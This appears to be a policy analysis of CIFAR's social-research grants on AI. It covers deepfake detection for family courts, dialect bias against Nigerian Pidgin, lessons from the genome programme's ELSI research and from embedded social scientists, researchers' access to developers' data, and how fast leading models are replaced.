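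Her network's free tool would give a confidence level and the reasons for it, such as an inconsistent shadow. The network does not expect to catch everyone. Grossman told the Canadian Press, in CFJC Today's *Real or fake?* (2025), that people who bring fakes to family court use their phones and free programs, so even an imperfect tool would help. That goal is reasonable but has been hard to meet so far. McConvey and colleagues made most of their fakes in a single attempt with consumer software, and the best existing detector still missed over half. Grossman's argument therefore depends on the network building a much better detector. The network's benchmark also contains only images, while one of her examples from family disputes is a recording of a parent screaming at the children.

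Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist in the network, compared the work to "hitting a moving target" because image generators keep improving. Grossman expects a basic working product within the two years of funding and has already considered where to find money to maintain it.

### Dialect bias in Nigerian Pidgin

The second network studies how AI treats speakers of Nigerian Pidgin. CIFAR's *Mitigating Dialect Bias* defines dialect bias as the systematic misreading of someone's language variety as toxic, inappropriate or harmful. For example, a filter trained only on standard English might classify "How body?", an ordinary Pidgin greeting, as a remark about someone's figure. The network's Canadian and Nigerian members plan to develop tests, technical remedies and policy proposals with Pidgin speakers.

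They have yet to report how common the problem is. *Canadian Leadership for Inclusive AI Governance in the Global South* (Mohanna, Ogbuokiri and Seyyed-Kalantari, 2026), a September editorial whose authors include the network's two directors, says the extent of bias against African English dialects "remains unknown". Other groups have found suggestive evidence. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that 9 of 10 models associated a variety it labels NP, probably Nigerian Pidgin, with negative adjectives when judging a tenant. This is prejudice about the speaker, a different fault from misreading a harmless message as abuse.

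The closest evidence on misreading comes from another dialect, African-American English. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that a widely used model for detecting abuse scored it 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. Ghimire emphasised that the harm also depends on the threshold at which a website removes posts. If a harmless post scores 0.30 in standard English and 0.54 in the dialect, a threshold of 0.5 removes only the dialect version, while a threshold of 0.6 removes neither.

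A good test for Pidgin would use messages with the same meaning in both varieties, so that a difference in scores could not come from a difference in content. It would also need enough examples. *Wazobia Eval* (Okoye, 2026), a separate benchmark from Lagos, has more than 550 examples for testing whether models understand emotion, sarcasm and culture in Pidgin. If these are spread evenly across its 16 categories of emotion, each has about 34. A model that got 70 per cent right in one category could have a true accuracy anywhere between 55 and 85 per cent.

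Test designers can confuse two different varieties that are both called Pidgin. In *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?*, Adelani and Shode (2024) compared Naija, which about 120 million people speak, with the West African Pidgin English that the BBC uses to reach several countries. The two differ in vocabulary and word order, and the models they tested worked only in the BBC's variety. A model could therefore score well on a benchmark made from BBC articles and still serve most Nigerians badly.

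### The case for interpretive methods

*Doing AI Differently*, an initiative based at the Alan Turing Institute, argues that the humanities should help shape AI systems from the start, instead of commenting on finished ones. The same thinking underlies the British-Canadian sandpits on interpretive technologies. *Computational Hermeneutics* (2026) makes this case in detail. Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation, and the paper argues that generative AI cannot avoid interpreting, because the meaning of a text depends on its setting, can differ between readers and is sometimes ambiguous.

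The written texts of Canada's Numbered Treaties say that First Nations surrendered their land, while many First Nations' oral histories describe an agreement to share it. A benchmark that accepts only one answer would mark one of these accounts wrong. The paper recommends that evaluators repeat their tests over time, involve people as well as machines, and measure cultural context as well as a model's output. For the treaties, historians and First Nations knowledge-keepers could judge whether a model explained both accounts and who holds them.

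*Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) evaluates the exchange between person and model. For example, two students may receive the same reading of a treaty from a chatbot, but one copies it while the other checks it against an oral history. Such judgements are harder to compare than test scores, because if different panels assess this year's model and next year's, a change in the result may come from the panel. Having one panel assess both models would reduce the problem but cost more.

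The best evidence that such work can change anything comes from spaceflight. After NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who had reconstructed the *Challenger* decision from documents and interviews, joined the investigating board's staff. The board's report devoted a chapter to history as a cause of the accident and recommended an independent authority over technical requirements, which NASA then created. Vaughan's historical and ethnographic work contributed to this change, but only after a second disaster.

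The examples from AI are more modest. Adelani and Shode combined language history and interviews with volunteer Wikipedia contributors with their statistical analysis. Their work changed what a careful designer should test, although the main evidence came from the statistics and translation experiments. In the courts network, legal knowledge shaped the benchmark. McConvey and colleagues sorted their fakes by what a photograph could prove, which led them to include small edits that tests of fully synthetic images leave out. According to the technology company Animikii, Wikimedia and the Indigenous-owned firm Terri Janke and Company published a guide in Australia for contributors on asking who has the cultural authority to tell a story. Since many models are trained on Wikipedia, better articles could improve them, but that effect has not yet been shown.

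### Time, success and scale

Working with a community takes time that a small grant may not cover. Mackey and colleagues needed two years, the maximum length of a Catalyst Project, to reach a proof of concept. They respond that consulting people later takes more work, because a technology is easiest to change in its earliest stages. This argument is convincing for a system that the partners build themselves, but less so for a commercial chatbot, whose developer made the main decisions long before any community saw it.

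Success is also hard to define in advance. Mackey and colleagues began with no fixed view of their technology's design or purpose, to avoid steering their partners towards one. But without a fixed purpose, there is little to judge the project against. If a community tried a chatbot for a year and then rejected it, the supplier would see a failure, even though the community's governance had worked. Lemieux's team could avoid some of this by agreeing with its partners beforehand on how to judge the process, for example by whether the partners could refuse a request and have that refusal respected.

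Governance that succeeds in one community might not work in another. Practitioners reply that communities do not need identical rules. Mackey and colleagues designed shared software that lets each community choose its own voting rules, and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* suggests linking local bodies in layers, as Ostrom's eighth principle recommends. But shared software can spread without any evidence that the governance works. A trial in three communities that make decisions differently would provide better evidence than a longer trial in one, but with at most C$140,000, the team may have to limit the trial to one community.

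## What earlier programmes changed, and how findings get used

A finding about AI reduces harm only if someone who can change a model, a product or a rule acts on it. Since 1990, the US government has paid scholars to study the social effects of new technologies, and other governments have followed. Those programmes show what such research can change and where its influence tends to end.

### The American genome programme

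In October 1988 James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, told a press conference that the Human Genome Project would spend part of its budget studying its own effects on society. The project was a public effort to read the full human genetic sequence, and many people feared that insurers and employers would use genetic information against them. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces the programme that followed, known as ELSI (ethical, legal and social implications). It began in 1990 with 3 per cent of the genome budget at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The share rose to 5 per cent in 1991, and in 1993 Congress made that the legal minimum. In 2021 ELSI received US$23 million of the US$437 million that the NIH genome institute spent on outside research.

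By 2014 the ELSI programme had awarded nearly US$317 million to more than 480 projects (Benowitz, 2014, *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The Elsi Experiment*). The average was about US$660,000 per project, whereas a CIFAR SSH team can receive at most about US$100,000.

CIFAR's eight projects also take about 4 per cent of a larger budget, but that budget is for AI safety, whereas ELSI's share came out of the money for genome science itself. If Canada had applied a 5 per cent rule to the C$2.3 billion in its 2026 AI strategy, social research would have received C$115 million, about 100 times the cost of the eight projects.

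ELSI's clearest successes were in everyday medical and research practice. Boyer and McEwen, who both directed the programme, describe several of them in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*. In 1991 ELSI invited proposals on screening healthy people for the cystic fibrosis gene, which they could pass on to their children. It funded seven studies and had the researchers meet regularly to compare results. In 1997, six years after the call for proposals, an NIH conference used those results to recommend how doctors should offer the test. The professional bodies for obstetricians and medical geneticists later based their guidelines on the recommendations.

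A second case met more resistance. Scientists had long reused anonymous tissue samples without asking the donors. After researchers questioned this practice in several ELSI-funded studies, a group of experts recommended in 1995 that scientists get new consent from donors or obtain a formal waiver. Many scientists objected that this would take time and money and slow medical progress, but institutions eventually adopted the recommendations. Researchers now generally ask about future use when they first collect a sample. Boyer and McEwen suggest that a later ELSI study helped change attitudes because it found that most donors were willing to allow reuse and simply wanted to be asked, but they give more credit to growing awareness that "anonymous" DNA can easily identify a person.

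ELSI staff also changed the genome project itself. In 1995 it became clear that most of the first reference sequence would come from one person's DNA. If anyone identified the donor, that person and their relatives could face discrimination. The project's scientists did not at first see this as a serious problem, but after ELSI experts objected, the project recruited more donors under a new consent procedure.

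### Credit for the 2008 law

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars US health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people. Boyer and McEwen write that ELSI's early work on discrimination provided a foundation for the law. Benowitz says the research helped lead to it, and Dolan and colleagues list it among ELSI's concrete results. None of these sources is fully independent. Benowitz handled communications for the genome institute, and Dolan and colleagues' affiliations include a centre that ELSI funds.

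Critics counter that nearly every US state had passed its own law on genetic privacy or discrimination before 2008, with little or no input from ELSI research. Supporters of the federal bill argued that fear of discrimination kept people from taking genetic tests and joining studies, but they could cite hardly any ELSI research as evidence. Francis Collins, who ran the genome institute, was also urging Congress to act. In the critics' view, the federal law passed largely because it removed an obstacle to genetic science.

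The two accounts are compatible, since scholars may have defined the problem years before most legislators took an interest in it, and scientists may then have supplied the political pressure. An earlier law has a better-documented connection to ELSI. In 1992 an ELSI task force on insurance sent its recommendations to the White House group on health reform, which included them in its 1993 bill. The bill failed, but a 1996 law barred insurers from treating a genetic risk as a pre-existing condition when the person had no disease. ELSI's supporters give no comparable chain of documents for the 2008 law, so it is fair to say that ELSI contributed to that law, but not that it produced it.

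The bioethicist Wylie Burke thinks such disputes are a poor way to judge researchers. Burke (2014) points out in *Translating “ELSI” into Policy* that policymakers have many considerations besides evidence, so good research may change nothing. Burke would judge scholars on the quality of their work and their efforts to communicate it, and the programme as a whole by measures such as how often policymakers cite it or invite its researchers to take part. This is sensible, although a programme could do well on all of those measures without reducing any harm. CIFAR instead gave promised societal impact the greatest weight in choosing projects.

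### Whether the research served the science

The most serious charge against ELSI is that it protected genome science from criticism. Watson encouraged this suspicion when he said that the programme "kept us from being attacked" (quoted in *Grand Challenges in Global Health*).

ELSI originally had a working group with some freedom to develop policy. In early 1996 Collins vetoed the group's plan for a collection of essays on behavioural genetics. The group's head, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in protest at what she saw as interference with its budget and positions. The sociologist Troy Duster, who replaced her temporarily, wanted the group to be independent and suggested splitting the money equally between genome science and its social consequences. Collins replied that the group was not a free-standing commission and its autonomy had to be limited. An outside review then recommended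 moving policy work to a new committee in the US health department, and the remaining members resigned. The advisory groups that followed mainly reviewed grants and suggested priorities.

Accounts differ on whether this was a purge. Dolan and colleagues report that Collins and an official at the Department of Energy, the project's other funder, ordered the review after Andrews resigned. Boyer and McEwen call the review part of a routine five-year planning process and leave out the veto. They also say the group was badly placed to influence national policy. That seems right, since a committee that advises a research institute has no authority over insurers. But the new committee in the health department did not replace the body that had been lost, which was close to the science and could criticise it in public.

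The choice of topics further supports the charge. By about 2007 ELSI had funded a great deal of research on consent, privacy and the use of tests in clinics. It had funded none on the use of embryonic stem cells, then one of the fiercest disputes in biology, or on whether genetics deserved so large a share of health spending. ELSI researchers therefore influenced how scientists treated their donors and patients, but had almost no influence over which science the government paid for. A similar programme for AI might improve how developers test chatbots on vulnerable users without funding any research on whether developers should sell chatbots to those users.

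### Genome Canada's requirement

Canada tried to bring social research closer to the laboratory through Genome Canada's GE3LS programme, short for genomics and its ethical, environmental, economic, legal and social aspects. Genome Canada, a non-profit set up in 2000, has received C$1.5 billion from the federal government, according to ISED's *Evaluation of Genome Canada* (2020).

Kosseim and Chapman (2011), who both managed GE3LS at the time, recount in *Science and Society* how the requirement grew stricter over a decade. In a 2003 competition, applicants only had to take account of any relevant social issues. By 2008 they needed a plan for dealing with them, and in 2010 Genome Canada told GE3LS co-applicants to write their own scholarly research plan and take an active part throughout the project. Large applied projects must still include GE3LS research.

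These projects typically cost C$5 million to C$10 million, so a social scientist on the team has colleagues, data and a decision to influence, which a small independent grant may not provide. However, the project sets the research agenda. Genome Canada's *Genomics in society* requires the social questions to be "aligned with, and complementary to, the overall project goals". ISED describes the research as investigating what may help or hinder uptake of the project's product. A sociologist on a project to develop a genetically improved salmon would therefore find it easier to get money to study why shoppers distrust the fish than whether anyone needs it.

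Working side by side did not guarantee influence either. Eric Meslin, the bioethicist who chaired an expert review of the scheme, said afterwards in Genome Canada's *GE3LS Talk with Dr. Eric Meslin* that "simply putting a GE3LS researcher into the lab is not especially impactful". His panel still thought the model worth keeping, but wanted Genome Canada to make collaboration easier and give the work stronger national leadership. Partly in response, Genome Canada launched three separate interdisciplinary projects in March 2020, according to Ontario Genomics' *Genomics in Society Interdisciplinary Research Teams (GiSIRT)*.

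*Behind the scenes with genomics researchers* (Mont'Alverne, Bradford and colleagues, 2024) reports an embedded team's interviews with people from eight research groups that were developing wetlands to clean wastewater from Alberta's oil sands. The scientists explained that regulators had not set a safe level for the main pollutants, so the project had no fixed target to meet. One scientist was uneasy about how Indigenous communities would receive the addition of microbes to the environment, and another wondered whether people would accept it at all. An embedded team can help a project learn such things early. But the interviews were not in the original plan, and the paper describes the scientists' views without reporting any change in their work.

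### Social scientists beside engineers

The United States extended the ELSI idea to nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. In 2005 the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, set up centres for nanotechnology in society at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. In 2008 the Arizona centre helped organise panels of citizens at six sites to discuss using technology to enhance human abilities, but no agency had promised to act on their recommendations.

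Erik Fisher of Arizona State University ran Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), a project that placed a social scientist or humanist in a laboratory beside working scientists and engineers for about 12 weeks. According to CSPO, a science-policy centre at the university, ten doctoral students were to carry out 20 coordinated studies. *Sociotechnical integration research*, a later summary, reports a total of more than two dozen laboratories on three continents.

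The visitor meets each participant regularly and asks about a decision they are about to make. They discuss four things:

- **Opportunity:** the decision itself.
- **Considerations:** what the participant should take into account.
- **Alternatives:** other ways to handle it.
- **Outcomes:** the most likely choice and its consequences.

The visitor is supposed to ask questions without recommending anything. Suppose an engineer at an AI company is deciding how long to keep records of what its agents do during tests. She first mentions storage costs and privacy. When the visitor asks what else might matter, she realises someone may need the records to investigate an accident. If the company deleted them after a week, nobody could trace a problem that began two months earlier, so she decides to keep them for a year.

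Fisher calls such a shift "midstream modulation" because it happens during research, after the funding decision and before the product reaches the public. It has up to three stages: something influences a decision unnoticed, the researcher notices the influence, and the researcher deliberately does something different. The STIR summary reports all three, including changes to materials and research directions.

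In *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026) followed early-career scientists on a large German project through 12 weekly sessions and gave them the same interview before and after. One participant at first named only project partners and companies as having a stake in the work, but afterwards also mentioned the people who would breathe the air in public spaces where the technology might be used. Another became more sympathetic to the public's reactions to scientific advice.

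This is weak evidence that the sessions improve research. The study began with five people, one of whom dropped out for lack of time, and had no comparison group. After 12 weeks with someone who kept asking about society, a participant may simply have learned what to say. A better test would randomly assign some teams to the sessions and others to ordinary meetings, then have outsiders compare the teams' technical decisions without knowing which teams had attended the sessions.

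*Technology assessment in science and engineering* discusses some scholars' objection that such integration is impossible because the scientists have much more power than their visitors. Experience in genomics partly supports this objection. ELSI researchers who joined a genetic screening project called GeneScreen from the start had every opportunity to speak, but could identify only a few occasions when they changed its direction or confirmed it after careful thought. They blamed gaps in knowledge and shortages of time and money, not deliberate exclusion.

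### What is different about AI

In both AI and genomics, the government wants the public to adopt the technology but also funds research that might give people reasons not to.

The government has much less control over AI, however. NIH paid for much of the Human Genome Project and could make consent a condition of funding. CIFAR's grants go to university researchers, so CIFAR can set conditions for them but not for the companies whose chatbots they study. Even in genomics, the public project's standards applied only to the project itself. Years after the project recruited more donors, a company announced a sequence based on the DNA of a single well-known scientist.

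The other main difference is that AI products are already in use. Critics accused early ELSI scholars of "speculative ethics", or exaggerating harms from tests nobody had yet taken. Researchers studying chatbots can measure harms directly, but developers and customers have already made choices that are hard to undo. The genome project could recruit new donors before it published its sequence, but a hospital that learns of a problem with its chatbot may already have a three-year contract and staff who depend on it.

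### Access to models and data

The access researchers need depends on their question. For a persuasion experiment, a paid connection to a commercial model is enough, because the researchers set up the conversations and keep the records. But they cannot see how the developer trained the model, and the developer may withdraw it before anyone can repeat the experiment. A team can keep a copy of an openly available model indefinitely, but that model may not be the one most people use.

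Research on ordinary use is harder because the developer holds the records. The four-week study of loneliness and ChatGPT by Fang, Liu and colleagues had OpenAI employees among its authors, and the companion research used the company's usage data. Such partnerships produce knowledge that outsiders could not get alone, but they also let the company decide which questions to support, much as the genome institute did with ELSI.

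Users can instead donate their own chat histories. This works for studying common behaviour but not rare harm. If one user in 1,000 develops a dangerous dependence on a chatbot, a sample of 2,000 donors would include two such people on average, with about a one in seven chance of including none. People in serious trouble may also be less likely to volunteer.

The EU's Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The Act covers a chatbot only if the European Commission classifies it as one of these services.

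How a developer makes decisions is the hardest thing to study. Even after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI invited outside investigators to examine only one week of its agents' behaviour. A STIR-style study would require a company to admit a social scientist for 12 weeks and give up any right to veto the researcher's publications.

CIFAR offered to introduce applicants to computer scientists and help them recruit postdoctoral fellows, but its call did not provide for access to developers' data. The Canadian AI Safety Institute is better placed than a single professor to negotiate that access, and one agreement could serve several teams. Such an agreement might help the research more than a modest increase in each grant.

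### Results that companies and lawmakers have used

The clearest case of a developer using social research is a small one. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights to their constitution, based on its experiment with public input. The company had helped run that experiment, so the finding did not have to reach it from outside.

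OpenAI's case is more like the dispute over the 2008 genetics law. In March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that heavier users of ChatGPT were more emotionally dependent on it. In August, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. In October, the company said that it had worked with more than 170 mental-health experts to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, and would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. The research may have helped OpenAI decide what to measure, and the lawsuit may have made it act sooner.

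Lawmakers can create demand for research by requiring its use. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. A company cannot develop such a method quickly, so it will have to use questionnaires and techniques that psychologists have already tested.

In the Anthropic case and the cystic fibrosis studies, someone had arranged in advance for the result to reach people who could use it. Dolan and colleagues conclude from ELSI's history that funders should specify who is responsible for turning research into policy, rather than expect academics to do it. CIFAR lets its teams spend money on policy development and prototypes, which helps. But the teams' required reports go to CIFAR, and its call does not assign responsibility for passing findings on to a regulator or a developer. Naming a contact at the health department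 for Michael Inzlicht's study of medical chatbots, for example, would cost almost nothing.

### Two-year projects and seven-week leaders

CIFAR opened its call on 3 October 2025 and required projects to start before 31 March 2026. A two-year project will therefore end by about 31 March 2028, roughly 130 weeks after the call opened. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that leading models from February 2024 to June 2026 stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks. If every leader lasted that long, the leading model would change about 18 times in those 130 weeks, including about 15 times during the two years of research.

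This is only a rough guide, because the number of changes depends on the mean time a model spends at the top, and a few long stays would raise the mean above the median. With a mean of ten weeks, there would be 13 changes in 130 weeks. A new leading model may also be only slightly better than the last, and many people never use it. A clinic may run the same version of a chatbot for a year or more, so a study of that version could still be useful to the clinic's patients after the model has fallen well behind newer ones.

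ELSI worked on a different timescale. Its cystic fibrosis studies took six years to produce recommendations, long enough for about 45 seven-week leaders, but the gene they concerned was the same at the end as at the beginning. How well a finding about AI lasts depends on what it is mainly about:

| Example of a finding | Mainly about | After a new model appears |
|---|---|---|
| How often a chatbot makes false claims | The model | Researchers must measure it again |
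| Whether a caring tone makes patients accept bad advice | People | Likely to hold if the new tone is similar |
| Which voting rule resists manipulation | Mathematical assumptions | Holds wherever the assumptions do |
| How a community can refuse a request for its data | An institution | Holds unless the new system needs different data |
| Why staff failed to act on a warning | An organisation | May hold until the organisation changes |

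Findings about people can also go out of date. Someone who has used chatbots for five years may react to them differently from someone who started last month, so an experiment on Canadian voters in 2026 may not describe the same voters in 2030. Findings about organisations and institutions can stay valid after several models have been replaced, but researchers have little access to developers' decisions, and CIFAR funded only one project that will test an institution in practice.

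Experimenters can make their results useful for longer by testing several models at once. Suppose a safeguard reduces false beliefs by 5, 6, 8 and 9 points with four different chatbots, an average of 7. If the next chatbot resembles those four, a standard calculation puts its likely result between about 0.5 and 13.5 points, even before allowing for chance variation among participants. That range is wide, but a regulator could conclude from it that the safeguard will probably help and that the size of the effect needs checking. A team that had tested only the fourth chatbot would have reported 9 points without knowing how far to trust that figure for the next one. Dividing the same participants among four models need not cost more, although the estimate for each model becomes less precise.

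Teams can also release results before the project ends, for example with their first-year reports in spring 2027, when the models they studied are more likely to be in use than in 2028. Members of ELSI's consortia met throughout the research and could compare results before publication. Similarly, at CIFAR's annual meeting in fall 2026, the three teams that study how chatbots change beliefs could agree to include the same chatbot and the same set of questions in their studies. They could then repeat that shared part when a new model appeared, without waiting for another two-year grant.
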